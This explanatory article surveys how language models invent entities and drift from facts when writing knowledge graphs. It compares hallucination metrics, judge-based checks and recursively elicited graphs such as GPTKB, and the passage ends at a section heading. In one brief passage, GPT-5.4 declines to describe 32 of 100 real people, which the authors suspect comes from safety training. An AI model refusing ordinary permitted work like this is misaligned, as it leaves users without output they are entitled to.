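# Invented entities and factual drift in knowledge graphs written by language models, and whether constrained prompts reduce them

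## What do language models write into knowledge graphs, and what can go wrong?

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which nodes represent things in the world and labelled links represent the relations between them. The phrase goes back to at least 1972, but its present sense dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Companies such as Amazon, eBay and Microsoft followed with their own. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) calls the definition contentious and defines the term broadly as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world. Many knowledge graphs are private and serve web search, shops or banks. The best-known open ones include Wikidata, which volunteers build, and DBpedia, which software extracts from Wikipedia.

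A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, (Santiago, capitalOf, Chile) records that Santiago is the capital of Chile. The subject is an entity, which is anything the graph has a node for, such as a city, a film or a protein. The object can be an entity too, or a plain value such as a date. If nobody knows when a festival starts, the graph has no triple for its start date, so a missing triple is not evidence that a fact is false.

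An ontology lists the entity types and relations that a graph allows, with rules on which types each relation may link. *RDF 1.2 Schema* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), supplies the usual vocabulary and calls types *classes*. A relation's *domain* is the class its subjects belong to, and its *range* is the class its objects belong to. For example, the relation "author" might have the domain Document and the range Person. W3C leaves open how software should use this information. A reasoning program can infer new facts from it, and a data checker can use it to look for mistakes.

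The two uses can give different results even with a simple ontology. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) uses a toy ontology in which anything that has a birth date is a person. Suppose a graph gives the city of Dublin a birth date. A reasoner infers that Dublin is a person and reports no error unless another rule states that no city is a person. A checker flags the triple even without that rule, because the graph lists Dublin as a city. A prompt that shows a model an ontology and tells it to stay within it relies on the checker's reading.

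Graphs also contain short prose descriptions that say what each entity is, mainly to distinguish entities that share a name. Wiki Education's *A Wikidata item* lists several people called Douglas Adams who have Wikidata entries, including an English writer, a British painter, an American engineer and an American cricket player. Wikidata therefore lets two entries share a name or a description, but not both, according to WDQS Tutorial's *Adding description*.

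Software also uses these texts. *FactNet* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the descriptive material from 16.2 units per entity to 9.4 by leaving out infoboxes and tables. The mean reciprocal rank of SimKGC, a model that predicts missing facts partly from text, fell from 0.312 to 0.281. This score reaches 1 when the right entity always comes first. The scores of models that use only the structure of the graph did not change. So a poor description can do damage beyond its own entry by worsening the predictions of any model that reads it.

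### Four tasks, by what the model has to go on

*LLMs+Graphs* (Khan, Sun and Huang, 2026) lists six kinds of work that language models now do for knowledge graphs, from building them to answering questions over them. In four tasks, the model writes content that ends up in the graph, and these tasks differ in how much information the model is given.

Extraction gives the model the most to work from. The prompt contains a text, and the model returns the triples that the text states. Older systems used separate programs to find the names, match them to entities and work out the relations, so mistakes at each stage carried over to the next. A language model does all of this in one pass. Bian (2025), in *LLM-Empowered Knowledge Graph Construction*, distinguishes schema-based extraction, which uses a set of types and relations fixed beforehand, from schema-free extraction, in which the model chooses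 relations as it goes. In both cases, anyone can check the output against the text.

Knowledge graph completion means filling in a missing part of a triple, usually the object, in an existing graph. Lo and Lim (2023), in *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, took 100 triples from DBpedia, hid the final entity of each, and gave three models the subject, the relation and a bare instruction to complete the line. The models had no source text, so they had to rely on their training. One query was about the education of the film director Tim Burton. DBpedia listed Burbank High School, and all three models answered the California Institute of the Arts, which Burton did attend but DBpedia did not list. GPT-4, the strongest of the three, scored 68.1% when answers had to match DBpedia's word for word, and 87.3% when any factually correct answer counted.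 Those models are long out of date, but true answers that the reference graph lacks are still awkward to score.

A model that recalls triples from memory has no existing graph to work from either. The main example is GPTKB, a graph that researchers built entirely from a GPT model's output. They first asked the model for triples about a single seed entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model then identified the named entities among the objects of those triples, each of these became a new subject, and the process repeated. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that the original run produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities and was capped at a depth of 10 from the seed.

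A recalled graph is not always meant to be accurate. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for building such graphs on any topic, describes the result as a way to inspect what a model believes, with false beliefs deliberately included. A false triple in such a graph is a finding about the model, but it becomes an error when someone uses the graph as a source of facts about the world.

Models also write entity descriptions. The prompt may contain just a name, a few triples, or an older description to rewrite. The output is prose, so one sentence can contain several facts. Unlike in the other tasks, the characteristic risk is that the model describes the wrong entity. If the prompt contains only "Douglas Adams", the model has to guess which one, and it may write an accurate paragraph about the novelist for the painter's entry.

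### The Einstein sentence: true and unsupported

Tiwari, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Aware Prompting for Knowledge Graph Construction from Text*, illustrate extraction with a single sentence about Albert Einstein. It gives his birth in Ulm, Germany, in 1879, his profession as a theoretical physicist, and his development of the theory of relativity. Four triples follow from it:

- (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Ulm)
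- (Albert Einstein, birthDate, 1879)
- (Albert Einstein, profession, theoretical physicist)
- (Albert Einstein, developed, theory of relativity)

They contrast these with four examples of what a model can add: Einstein's nationality was Swiss, he won the Nobel Prize, he studied at ETH Zurich, and he married Mileva Marić. All four are true, but none appears in the sentence.

Extraction is supposed to record what a document states, so a true statement that is missing from the document counts as an error. This may be pedantic for a graph about Einstein, but it matters when a hospital extracts triples from a patient's notes. A plausible addition from general medical knowledge describes the typical patient, and nobody reading the graph can tell it from the facts in the notes. Tiwari and colleagues consider such additions most damaging in fields such as healthcare and law. *Extracting ontology-compliant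 knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) also counts a triple without evidence in the input text as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

Whether a triple is true is therefore a separate question from whether its source supports it, and a triple can also be supported but false. If a document wrongly places Einstein's birth in Munich, the triple (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Munich) is supported but false, while (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Ulm) is true but unsupported. A model that learned the correct birthplace in training may write Ulm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, treat this as a distinct failure, in which a model corrects a source it should have followed. The correction would help an encyclopedia editor but not an archivist recording what the document says.

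An *unsupported triple* is one that the given source does not state, whether or not it is true. A *false triple* is factually wrong, even if the source states it. When a model writes triples from memory, there is no source, so only the second term applies.

### Kinds of error

The crudest error is an entity that does not exist. In their completion experiment, Lo and Lim asked ChatGPT for the record label of a Tomb Raider soundtrack. The answer in DBpedia was Sony Classical Records, but ChatGPT replied with "Tomb Raider: Original Motion Picture Soundtrack", which they describe as a non-existent entity. Since the query was itself about a Tomb Raider soundtrack, ChatGPT probably invented a DBpedia-style identifier with no matching entry, rather than the soundtrack itself. Recalled graphs contain clearer cases. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the original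 GPTKB paper, reports that the graph includes supposedly fictional characters with made-up code names who do not appear in any existing fiction.

Mileva Marić was a real person and Einstein's wife, but the source sentence does not mention her. A program that compares names with the source text would therefore list her as a hallucinated entity, as it would an invented soundtrack, although her node refers to a real person and the soundtrack's refers to nothing. The literature uses "hallucinated entity" for both cases, so writers need to specify each time whether the entity is absent from the world or only from the source.

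A model can also join two real entities by a false link. Lo and Lim give the example (Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx), two actors who were never married to each other. They call this *content hallucination* and contrast it with *ontology hallucination*, a link that the ontology forbids, such as (Reading, location, Jamie Foxx), where Reading is the English town. In DBpedia, "location" can point only to places, and Foxx is a person.

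This distinction largely determines which errors an ontology can catch. The relation "spouse" links a person to a person. Winslet and Foxx are both people and the relation is on the list, so a program that checks the types in the triple accepts it, as it would for any two people. The same check rejects the Reading triple without using any facts about Reading.

Orzechowski and colleagues measured this gap in a related setting, where models write database queries instead of triples. They planted faults in correct queries to UniProt, a graph of proteins, and ran checks derived from UniProt's published ontology. The checks flagged 77.4% of the faulty queries that contained an invented identifier, but only 3.1% of those in which one entity replaced another of the same type, which is the counterpart of recording the wrong actor as Winslet's husband. They flagged none of the queries that kept their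 form but changed their meaning, for instance by counting only distinct values when the question called for all of them. The high figure for invented identifiers is also less useful than it looks, because 80.5% of those queries returned no rows, which made the fault apparent without the checks. Planted faults may differ from the mistakes models make unprompted, but the pattern follows from what a type check examines.

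Breaking the ontology is also different from being false. In the toy graph of Orzechowski and colleagues, a correct query for the population of Dublin is flagged because the ontology has no relation for population. Tiwari and colleagues call broken type rules *ontology misalignment* and use *hallucination* only for content the text does not support, while Lo and Lim use *hallucination* for both broken rules and false content. Einstein's Swiss nationality is thus a hallucination in the 2026 paper but would be correct under the 2023 paper's lenient scoring. These differences complicate comparisons of hallucination rates across papers.

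The last kind of error can occur even when every triple was true in its source graph. Hogan and colleagues imagine a tourist board that has one graph about Chile and acquires another about Cuba, both with a node called Santiago. If the board merges them, a single Santiago lies in both countries, with the attractions and bus routes of two cities attached to it. Unique identifiers prevent this (Wikidata's for the Chilean city is Q2887), but a model that writes plain names does not supply them. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a 38.4-million-triple successor to the first recalled graph, tries to separate such namesakes during construction. The opposite mistake splits one entity in two. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", two names for one rugby team that a naive program would turn into two nodes.

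### Factual drift

Each of these errors occurs in a single triple or node. "Factual drift" usually suggests something that develops, but the term has no settled definition. *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), for example, diagnoses "factual drift" by sorting statements about a video into supported, misplaced, fabricated and unverifiable. Its fabrication rate is the share of statements that are fabricated, regardless of where in an answer they occur. For knowledge graphs, it is more useful to define drift as generated content departing from the facts, or from the intended entity, as the text grows longer, the graph expands, or a model rewrites the content.

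Drift over a long text is the kind with the clearest measure. *Know When To Stop* (2024), which uses the older name *semantic drift*, studies models writing fact-rich passages on a topic. It scores how cleanly the correct facts separate from the incorrect ones in order of appearance. A passage that is right for five sentences and wrong for the next five has high drift, while one with many errors spread evenly has little. Several variants of LLaMA 2, a Meta model from 2023, got facts right first and wrong later, so one remedy is to stop the model early. These models are old, so the finding is best read as an illustration of the definition.

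*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* reports that, in a recalled graph seeded with Vannevar Bush, the share of entities whose existence a web search could confirm fell with each layer away from the seed before levelling off. Some of that drop could come from the test itself. The check used five search results per entity, and the outer layers may hold more obscure entities, which leave fewer traces on the web whether or not they are real.

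Rewriting causes drift even when nothing is added to the graph. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) fed the output of one translation step into the next and found that small changes of wording, meaning or fact accumulated. Adding languages or models to the chain often made the distortion worse. A follow-up, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, March 2026), found that repeated rephrasing sometimes settles into a small set of sentences and sometimes keeps producing new ones. A description that has stopped changing may still be wrong. Drift from rewriting is the main concern for graphs whose descriptions are periodically shortened, translated or refreshed by models.

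The remaining form is a bias toward the more common meaning of a name, which can occur even in a one-word answer. *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) tested systems that match names in historical texts to entities, and found that GENRE and mGENRE, which do this by generating text, tended to favor the more popular candidate. The same bias occurs with relations. Lo and Lim gave ChatGPT a passage saying that Tom Hanks and Gary Goetzman started the production company Playtone, and it linked the company to Hanks with the more common relation "owner" instead of "founder", the correct relation for the passage.

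Models can also choose a familiar name when they should reject every option, which is a problem for lesser-known people who share a name with someone famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that when "none of the above" was the right answer to a multiple-choice question, models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

### Restricting what the model may write

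*Constrained prompting* is any restriction in the prompt on what the model may write. It comes in four main forms:

- A context text, such as the entity's existing description, accompanies the request, and the model has to base its answer on that text.
- An ontology in the prompt lists the types and relations the model may use, often with each relation's domain and range.
- Slot filling gives the model a template of named fields, such as birthplace and occupation, to complete in place of free writing.
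- A fixed list of entities names every answer the model may give.

Templates and lists can include an *escape value*, a permitted answer such as null or "insufficient evidence" that lets the model leave a slot unfilled. In practice, prompts combine these devices. One prompt used by Tiwari and colleagues briefly describes the domain and range of every relation in plain language, gives one worked example, and asks for output in a strict format with an exact quotation from the source supporting each triple.

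A model can fail to comply with any of these requests. *Constrained decoding* instead enforces the rules during generation. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step a program blocks every token that would break the required format or go outside a permitted list. The model then cannot produce a forbidden relation, even if its training strongly favours one.

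How much this helps depends on what the program enforces. If it enforces only the ontology, it accepts (Kate Winslet, spouse, Jamie Foxx) because the ontology allows every part of that triple. Khan and colleagues mention a stricter design that stores a knowledge graph in a lookup tree and uses it to constrain what the model generates. A decoder that allows only links already in the graph would block the false Winslet marriage if the graph does not contain it. But it would also block real marriages missing from the graph, which completion is meant to add.

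## How are invented entities and facts counted, and can the counts be trusted?

Most published hallucination rates for extraction come from a program that searches the source text for the names in each triple. This check is practical for thousands of triples, but a text can contain the names without stating the fact. The rate also depends heavily on how strictly the program matches names. In one study, two ways of matching gave rates that differed by a factor of forty on the same triples. When a model writes a graph from memory, there is no source text, so researchers compare the graph with web search results, which works poorly for obscure entities.

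### Four measures and eight triples

The usual measures come from *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, or shared test set with scoring rules. It pairs about 18,000 sentences with 29 small ontologies and with the triples a system should extract. Four of its scores concern invention and the ontology. The last column below applies them to the eight Einstein triples, assuming that the ontology contains all eight relations. The sentence states four of these triples, and the other four are true additions from elsewhere.

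| Measure | Formula | Einstein triples |
|---|---|---|
| Subject hallucination (SH) | triples whose subject is in neither the sentence nor the ontology's list of types ÷ all triples | 0 ÷ 8 = 0 |
| Object hallucination (OH) | triples whose object is in neither the sentence nor the ontology's list of types ÷ all triples | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| Ontology conformance (OC) | triples whose relation is in the ontology ÷ all triples | 8 ÷ 8 = 1 |
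| Relation hallucination (RH) | triples whose relation is not in the ontology ÷ all triples | 0 ÷ 8 = 0 |

Einstein is the subject of every triple, so subject hallucination is 0. The sentence contains the objects "Ulm", "1879", "theoretical physicist" and "theory of relativity" but not "Swiss", "Nobel Prize", "ETH Zurich" or "Mileva Marić", so object hallucination is 0.5. This is the correct rate of unsupported triples, but not of false ones, because all eight triples are true.

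The score is correct only because each unsupported triple happens to introduce a new name. The triple (Albert Einstein, developed, Ulm) is nonsense, but it scores perfectly on all four measures because both names are in the sentence and the relation is in the ontology. A check of domain and range would reject it, since "developed" in the sense meant here doesn't apply to cities. Ontology conformance doesn't include this check, as Tiwari and colleagues pointed out when they used the same measures in 2026.

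This also happens in real output. One sentence in the benchmark says that the film *Aparajito* won the Golden Lion and another award at the Venice Film Festival. Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023, recorded the festival as the award. The source sentence contains the words "Venice Film Festival", so none of the hallucination measures counts the mistake.

Precision, the share of extracted triples that match the expected ones, does count it. But the benchmark computes precision only over relations that occur in the expected triples, because its annotators did not list every fact in every sentence. For the Einstein sentence, this rule discards the nationality, the prize, the university and the marriage before scoring. The four remaining triples are all correct, so precision is 1. A system can therefore add any number of unsupported facts without lowering its precision, as long as they use relations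 the annotators did not.

### Why relation hallucination falls by definition

Relation hallucination equals one minus ontology conformance. A paper that reports an improvement in both has reported one result twice.

A prompt can lower the relation hallucination score without making the extracted facts better supported by the source text. Suppose the ontology contains "spouse" but not "marriedTo". The triple (Albert Einstein, marriedTo, Mileva Marić) then counts as one relation hallucination among eight triples, for a score of 0.125. If the prompt lists the permitted relations, the model may write "spouse" instead, and the score falls to 0. The source sentence still does not mention Marić, so the triple is still unsupported.

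The measure also penalises supported facts. Vicuna-13B extracted the relation "directed" from a sentence naming Walt Disney as a co-director of *The Gallopin' Gaucho*. The ontology calls this relation "director", so the triple counted as a violation. Consistent names are useful because a database query for "director" will not find "directed", but they have little to do with whether a triple is true.

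Ranking models by how often they invent relations can put a less accurate model first. In 2025 Plu, Moreno Escobar and colleagues, in *Text2KGBench-LettrIA*, re-annotated 4,860 of the benchmark's sentences and tested a range of models on them. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of expected facts that the model found) and reaches 1 when both are perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invented no relations, but its F1 for relations between entities was only 0.71. Mistral Small 3.2, an open model that they trained further on the task, invented 1.1% of its relations and scored 0.83. Part of the gap in F1 probably arises because the Mistral model had been trained on the annotators' conventions and Gemini had not.

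### One set of triples, scored at 65.2% and 1.6%

Subject and object hallucination at least depend on the source text, but matching names is error-prone. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues reduced words to their stems so that "American" matches "America". Their program still counted "North Atlantic Treaty Organization" as a hallucination when the sentence said "NATO". The program can also be too lenient because it accepts part of a longer name as a match, so "York" would pass in a sentence about New York. Researchers also describe the measure inconsistently. Tiwari and colleagues attribute one high subject hallucination score to mismatched entity types, which are not part of the 2023 definition.

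In ordinary prose, pronouns and unstated subjects cause far more trouble than acronyms. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, measured how much. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick on Volvo's full annual report for 2024 and the first quarter of the text of Elekta's annual report for 2022/23. A program split the reports into chunks of five sentences, and each prompt contained one chunk, the whole ontology and a few worked examples.

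Nobody had annotated these reports with correct triples, so the team could not compute precision or recall. Instead, it checked whether each subject and object appeared in the chunk, using two methods. The strict method searched for the exact name. The hybrid method sent every name that failed this search, along with the chunk, to a second language model, a *judge*, which decided whether the text mentioned the entity in other words.

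For Gemini's triples from the Volvo report, the strict method gave hallucination rates of 65.2% for subjects and 22.5% for objects, while the hybrid method gave 1.6% and 0.24%. The researchers checked the names the strict method had flagged and found that Gemini had usually identified the right entity but changed the wording, often by writing out a name where the report had a pronoun or no subject.

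So 65.2% is far too high. It is harder to say whether 1.6% is right, because the team checked only ten of the judge's decisions, chosen at random. All ten were correct, but a judge that wrongly clears one name in ten would still get all ten right about 35% of the time. With that error rate, the true subject rate would be about 8%, five times the published one.

It is also unclear what the judge should accept. One of the paper's examples of a subject hallucination is "The Group", which a model gives as the owner of some net cash when the chunk names no owner. Elsewhere, the paper treats replacing an unstated subject with an explicit name as faithful extraction. A reader would need the rest of the report to know whose cash it was. With so many subjects of this kind, a small change in the judge's instructions could change the hallucination rate substantially.

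Neither method checks whether the chunk supports the whole triple. The sentence in that example gives net cash as "SEK 27.1 (27.5) bn", where the bracketed figure is presumably the previous year's. If a model recorded 27.5 as the current figure, the strict search would find the number in the chunk and pass it, so the judge would never receive it. Both the 65.2% and the 1.6% would omit this error, although it would matter more to an investor than a missing pronoun.

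### The fixed ontology and the induced one

The same study compared two kinds of ontology. The researchers wrote one by hand from the Volvo report and used it for both companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash built the other separately for each report, going through the text chunk by chunk and proposing types and relations that the list still lacked. All the rates below come from the hybrid method.

| Report | Model | Ontology | Conformance | Subject hallucination | Object hallucination |
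|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Manual | 100% | 1.6% | 0.24% |
| Volvo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Induced | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Volvo | Llama 4 Maverick | Manual | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Volvo | Llama 4 Maverick | Induced | 100% | 1.2% | 0.54% |
| Elekta | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Manual | 100% | 1.9% | 0.34% |
| Elekta | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Induced | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Elekta | Llama 4 Maverick | Manual | 89.4% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
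| Elekta | Llama 4 Maverick | Induced | 100% | 1.5% | 0.28% |

The induced ontology did at least as well on every measure. Wesslund and colleagues attribute this to its smaller size, which leaves the model fewer similar relations to confuse and more of the prompt for the text. The conformance result has a simpler explanation, which is that Gemini built each induced ontology from the same text that the models then extracted from, adding relations wherever the existing list did not cover a chunk. A model is therefore unlikely to produce relations outside the list.

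The fall in subject hallucination does not follow from any definition, so it is the more interesting result. But the study did not measure recall, so a model that returned one obvious triple per chunk would score perfectly in this table. The fall may have happened because a shorter list of relations led the models to write fewer and safer triples.

Every run included an ontology, so the experiment compares one restriction with another and can't show whether either reduces invention compared with a prompt that has no ontology. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement. Changing the ontology changed the subject hallucination rate by at most 2.7 percentage points, while changing the checking method changed it by almost 64.

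### Comparing with a reference graph

A stricter approach compares the model's graph with one that people have prepared, and counts everything extra as a hallucination. Ghanem and Cruz (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Construction*, pair the triples in the two graphs as closely as possible. Their hallucination rate is the number of unpaired generated triples divided by the number of pairs plus all unpaired triples. The omission rate is calculated the same way, using the reference triples that the model missed. If the reference for the Einstein sentence contains only the four stated facts, the hallucination rate is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 and the omission rate is 0. This method catches (Albert Einstein, developed, Ulm), which a search for names does not.

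In earlier work, Ghanem and Cruz instead counted the share of graphs that contained at least one hallucination. The Einstein graph scores 100% on that measure. If every graph a system produced had twenty triples and one was unsupported, the system would score 100% on the earlier measure and 5% on the later one. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it is a share of graphs or of triples.

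The bigger weakness is that the score depends on which facts the annotators recorded. Ghanem and Cruz tested Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, on WebNLG, a collection of short texts paired with triples. With seven worked examples from WebNLG in the prompt, the model's hallucination score was 17.9%. With six examples from another dataset, its score on the same test texts rose to 61.2%, while omissions fell from 21.1% to 7.6%. The new examples probably led the model to record more facts per text, including some that WebNLG's annotators leave out, but the score does not distinguish those from real inventions.

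Reference graphs contain mistakes too. In *OSKGC*, Wang and Iwaihara found WebNLG reference triples that disagree with their texts. One text says that people in Indiana speak American English, but the reference triple gives the language as "English Americans", an ethnic group. Another says who created the comic character Asterix, and the reference includes the alternative spelling "Astérix", which the text does not mention. A model that supplied this spelling from memory would score better than one that kept to the text, although a hallucination measure is meant to penalise such additions.

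More than a quarter of Text2KGBench's sentences come from WebNLG. Plu and colleagues found that the annotations for these sentences did not strictly follow the text and contained inconsistently written names and values, so they redid all of these annotations. Scores on the original and revised versions are not comparable, even for the same model.

### Checking against web search results

Often no reference graph covers the entities that a model recalls from memory, so a random sample of GPTKB's triples is checked against the web. For the first version, *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* searched for each sampled triple's subject and object together and kept the top five snippets. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether the snippets supported the triple, without drawing on its own knowledge.

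Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, define four labels for a triple:

- *True* means that web sources support it directly.
- *Plausible* means that it is consistent with the sources, but they do not state it.
- *Implausible* means that it is inconsistent with them.
- *False* means that they contradict it.

Entities get a similar scale of verifiable, plausible and unverifiable. These labels measure factual accuracy better than any search for names, since a false link between two real people can end up in the last category. But the "plausible" label makes accuracy hard to pin down. In the first GPTKB, 31% of sampled triples were true and 61% were plausible, so its accuracy is 31% or 92% depending on whether "plausible" counts as correct.

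Rare entities tend to fall into this gap, since real ones may be as hard to find online as invented ones. Hu and colleagues report that human checkers could verify 96% of entities in the second GPTKB, but 90.5% of those missing from Wikidata. They interpret the difference as a mildly higher risk of hallucination, but thinner web coverage could also explain it.

A web search can also make an invented entity look real. If an invented person has a common name, the search will return pages about real people, and a judge may mistake one of them for the person in the graph. A judge thinking of the wrong namesake may call a true triple false. Hu and colleagues therefore supply each entity's description along with its name.

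That description has a large effect on the judge's labels. According to *GPTKB 2.0*, the model judge labelled 92.8% of triples true and 0.5% false when it had the subject's description, and 80.0% true and 7.7% false when it didn't. The graph was the same in both cases, and the apparent error rate rose fifteenfold because the judge had less information about which entity each triple concerned. Human checkers seem to have similar trouble. They accepted 94.5% of a sample of triples with descriptions, but only 83.5% of another sample without descriptions from the same model, GPT-5.1.

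With descriptions, the human and model judges gave similar totals for true triples but differed more on false ones. People labelled 4 of 200 triples false (2%), and the model labelled 5 of 1,000 (0.5%). The samples were different and the counts very small, so the fourfold gap may be partly luck. Still, close agreement on true triples is weak evidence that a judge can find rare errors, and in a graph of 38 million triples, the difference between 2% and 0.5% is more than half a million false facts.

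### Ranking scores and factual accuracy

Research on knowledge graph completion mostly uses a different family of scores. The tester hides the object of a known triple, and the system ranks the graph's entities from most to least likely. If the hidden answer comes fourth, its rank is 4. Two scores summarise the ranks over N queries:

- Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) = (1/rank₁ + 1/rank₂ + … + 1/rank_N) ÷ N.
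- Hits@k = the number of queries whose hidden answer is among the top k ÷ N.

If the hidden answers to three queries are ranked 1, 2 and 10, MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) ÷ 3, or about 0.53. Hits@1 is 0.33, and Hits@10 is a perfect 1 even though the system ranked the hidden answer first for only one query. Similarly, SimKGC's score of 0.312 in the *FactNet* experiment does not mean that 31.2% of its predictions were true.

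Even Hits@1, which looks most like accuracy, only measures agreement with the graph. Suppose a system is asked where Tim Burton was educated. It ranks the California Institute of the Arts first, which is correct but missing from DBpedia, and Burbank High School second, which is in DBpedia. The query adds 0 to Hits@1 and 0.5 to the sum for MRR. A system that ranked Harvard first and Burbank second would get the same scores. Testers usually remove other correct answers from the ranking before scoring, but they can remove only those that the graph contains.

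These scores barely measure invented entities. A conventional completion model can only output entities already in the graph. A language model that writes its answer freely can invent one, but the scores count an invented name as a miss, the same as a real entity that is wrong.

The queries also come from graphs already built by people, which tend to cover well-known things. A test cannot reveal errors about subjects that its designers did not think to include, a problem that Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) call *availability bias* in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*. They audited a graph of 100 million triples that GPT-4.1 had written from memory and put its accuracy at 75%, well below estimates from earlier benchmarks.

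Standard ranking tests include only queries that have an answer. For a person who never married, the correct response to "spouse" is to add no triple, but a ranking always puts someone first. The tests leave out such queries, so their scores don't reflect this error.

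## How often do models invent entities when they write a graph from memory?

Web searches could not confirm the existence of 17% of the entities in the first large graph that a model wrote from memory. In the newest graph, a human checker could not confirm 2%. The share of triples rated true rose from 31% to 94.5% between the two graphs. The models improved, but much of that rise comes from changes in how researchers checked the triples. The share of false triples has not fallen since 2025, by the most comparable check available.

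### From one entity to millions

All of these graphs come from recursive elicitation, a loop in which a model writes triples about a seed entity and then about each named entity among their objects. The program adds each new name to the end of a queue, so it processes all entities one link from the seed before those two links away. The entities at each distance form a *layer* of the graph. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, the original GPTKB paper, reports that a run starting from Vannevar Bush reaches MIT in one link, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

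Two instructions in the prompt are relevant to invention. One is to return an empty list if the model does not know the subject. The other suggests writing 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. The researchers added these numbers because, without them, answers about Einstein and other subjects were too similar in length.

The model seems to have treated the suggested numbers of triples partly as quotas. In the finished graph, the number of triples per entity clusters around 10 (860,000 entities) and 50 (66,000 entities). A quota risks invented triples when the model can recall only four facts about a subject. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) varied the suggested numbers and checked the resulting triples against a fixed collection of web pages. The pages supported 77.7% of GPT-5.4's triples with the smallest numbers and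 71–73% with larger ones. Support for DeepSeek V3.2's triples fell further, from 68.6% to between 49% and 55%.

### Agent 71, Agent 72

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the first GPTKB in 27 hours for $3,500. The program asked it about 5.8 million names, and it returned at least one triple for half of them (2.9 million). Web searches confirmed 74% of the entities it described, made another 9% look plausible, and gave no support for the remaining 17%, which would be almost 500,000 entities across the whole graph. Some of these are presumably real but obscure, so the figure is not a count of invented entities. The judge rated 7% of the triples false.

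Fictional characters did worse than real people, partly because the model kept extending numbered series. The graph contains an Agent 71 and an Agent 72, and an Officer K.I.T.T. XV and an Officer K.I.T.T. XVI. Recursion can multiply such names because each one joins the queue as the subject of a new question, and the series stops only when the model returns an empty list.

Giordano and Razniewski tested how reliably models return an empty list, the correct answer, when prompted about an entity that doesn't exist. They made up 100 entities, some plausible (Valdora Strait) and some absurd (the National Archive of Future Events), and gave them to three models with the GPTKB prompt.

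| Model | Made-up entities it described | Triples it wrote about them | Triples per described entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 of 100 | 213 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 43 of 100 | 1,944 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 of 100 | 617 | 7 |

Both counts matter for a recursive graph, because any triple about an accepted name may introduce further names. Llama 4 Scout accepts almost any invented name but writes little about it, while DeepSeek V3.2 rejects more than half but writes 45 triples about each of the others. People made up the names in this test. A model may reject its own inventions less often, because they already look like something it would write.

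GPT-5.4's result is less impressive because the model also returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, all of whom have Wikipedia articles. An empty list from this model is therefore weak evidence that the subject does not exist. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training has made the model less likely to write about people.

### Further from the seed

In the first GPTKB, web searches confirmed 80% of the entities in the first five layers and about 70% of those in the tenth. The share that also appears in Wikidata fell to just over 20%. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant fall in the accuracy of triples with depth in the next version, which GPT-4.1 wrote, although deeper entities were again less likely to appear in Wikidata. They sampled 100 triples per layer, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so they could have missed a slow decline.

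The fall is larger when models write prose. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) ran the same kind of loop, starting from Vannevar Bush, but asked for encyclopedia articles and followed the links in each one to find new subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles. A second model picked out up to ten claims from each sampled article and compared them with the subject's Wikipedia page. Wikipedia supported 84.6% of the claims two links from the seed and 56.0% six links away. The paper's higher starting figure, 94% at one link, rests on only ten articles. Between two and six links, the share of claims that Wikipedia contradicted stayed at about 1%, while the share it neither supported nor contradicted rose from 14.4% to 43.0%.

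Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not write more falsehoods further out. They attribute the extra unverifiable claims to gaps in the evidence, treating them as mostly true. The data do not settle this, because a Wikipedia page can contradict an invented claim only if it covers the same point. Suppose the page on a minor engineer gives only a birth year and two patents, and the model adds a prize the engineer never won. The page doesn't mention prizes, so the claim counts as unverifiable. The contradiction rate would stay near 1% whether the extra claims were obscure truths or fabrications.

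There is good evidence that content becomes harder to confirm with distance, but much weaker evidence on whether it becomes less true. The practical effect is similar for users of the graph, because a fact that nobody can check is of little use even if it is right.

### GPT-4.1: more true triples and more false ones

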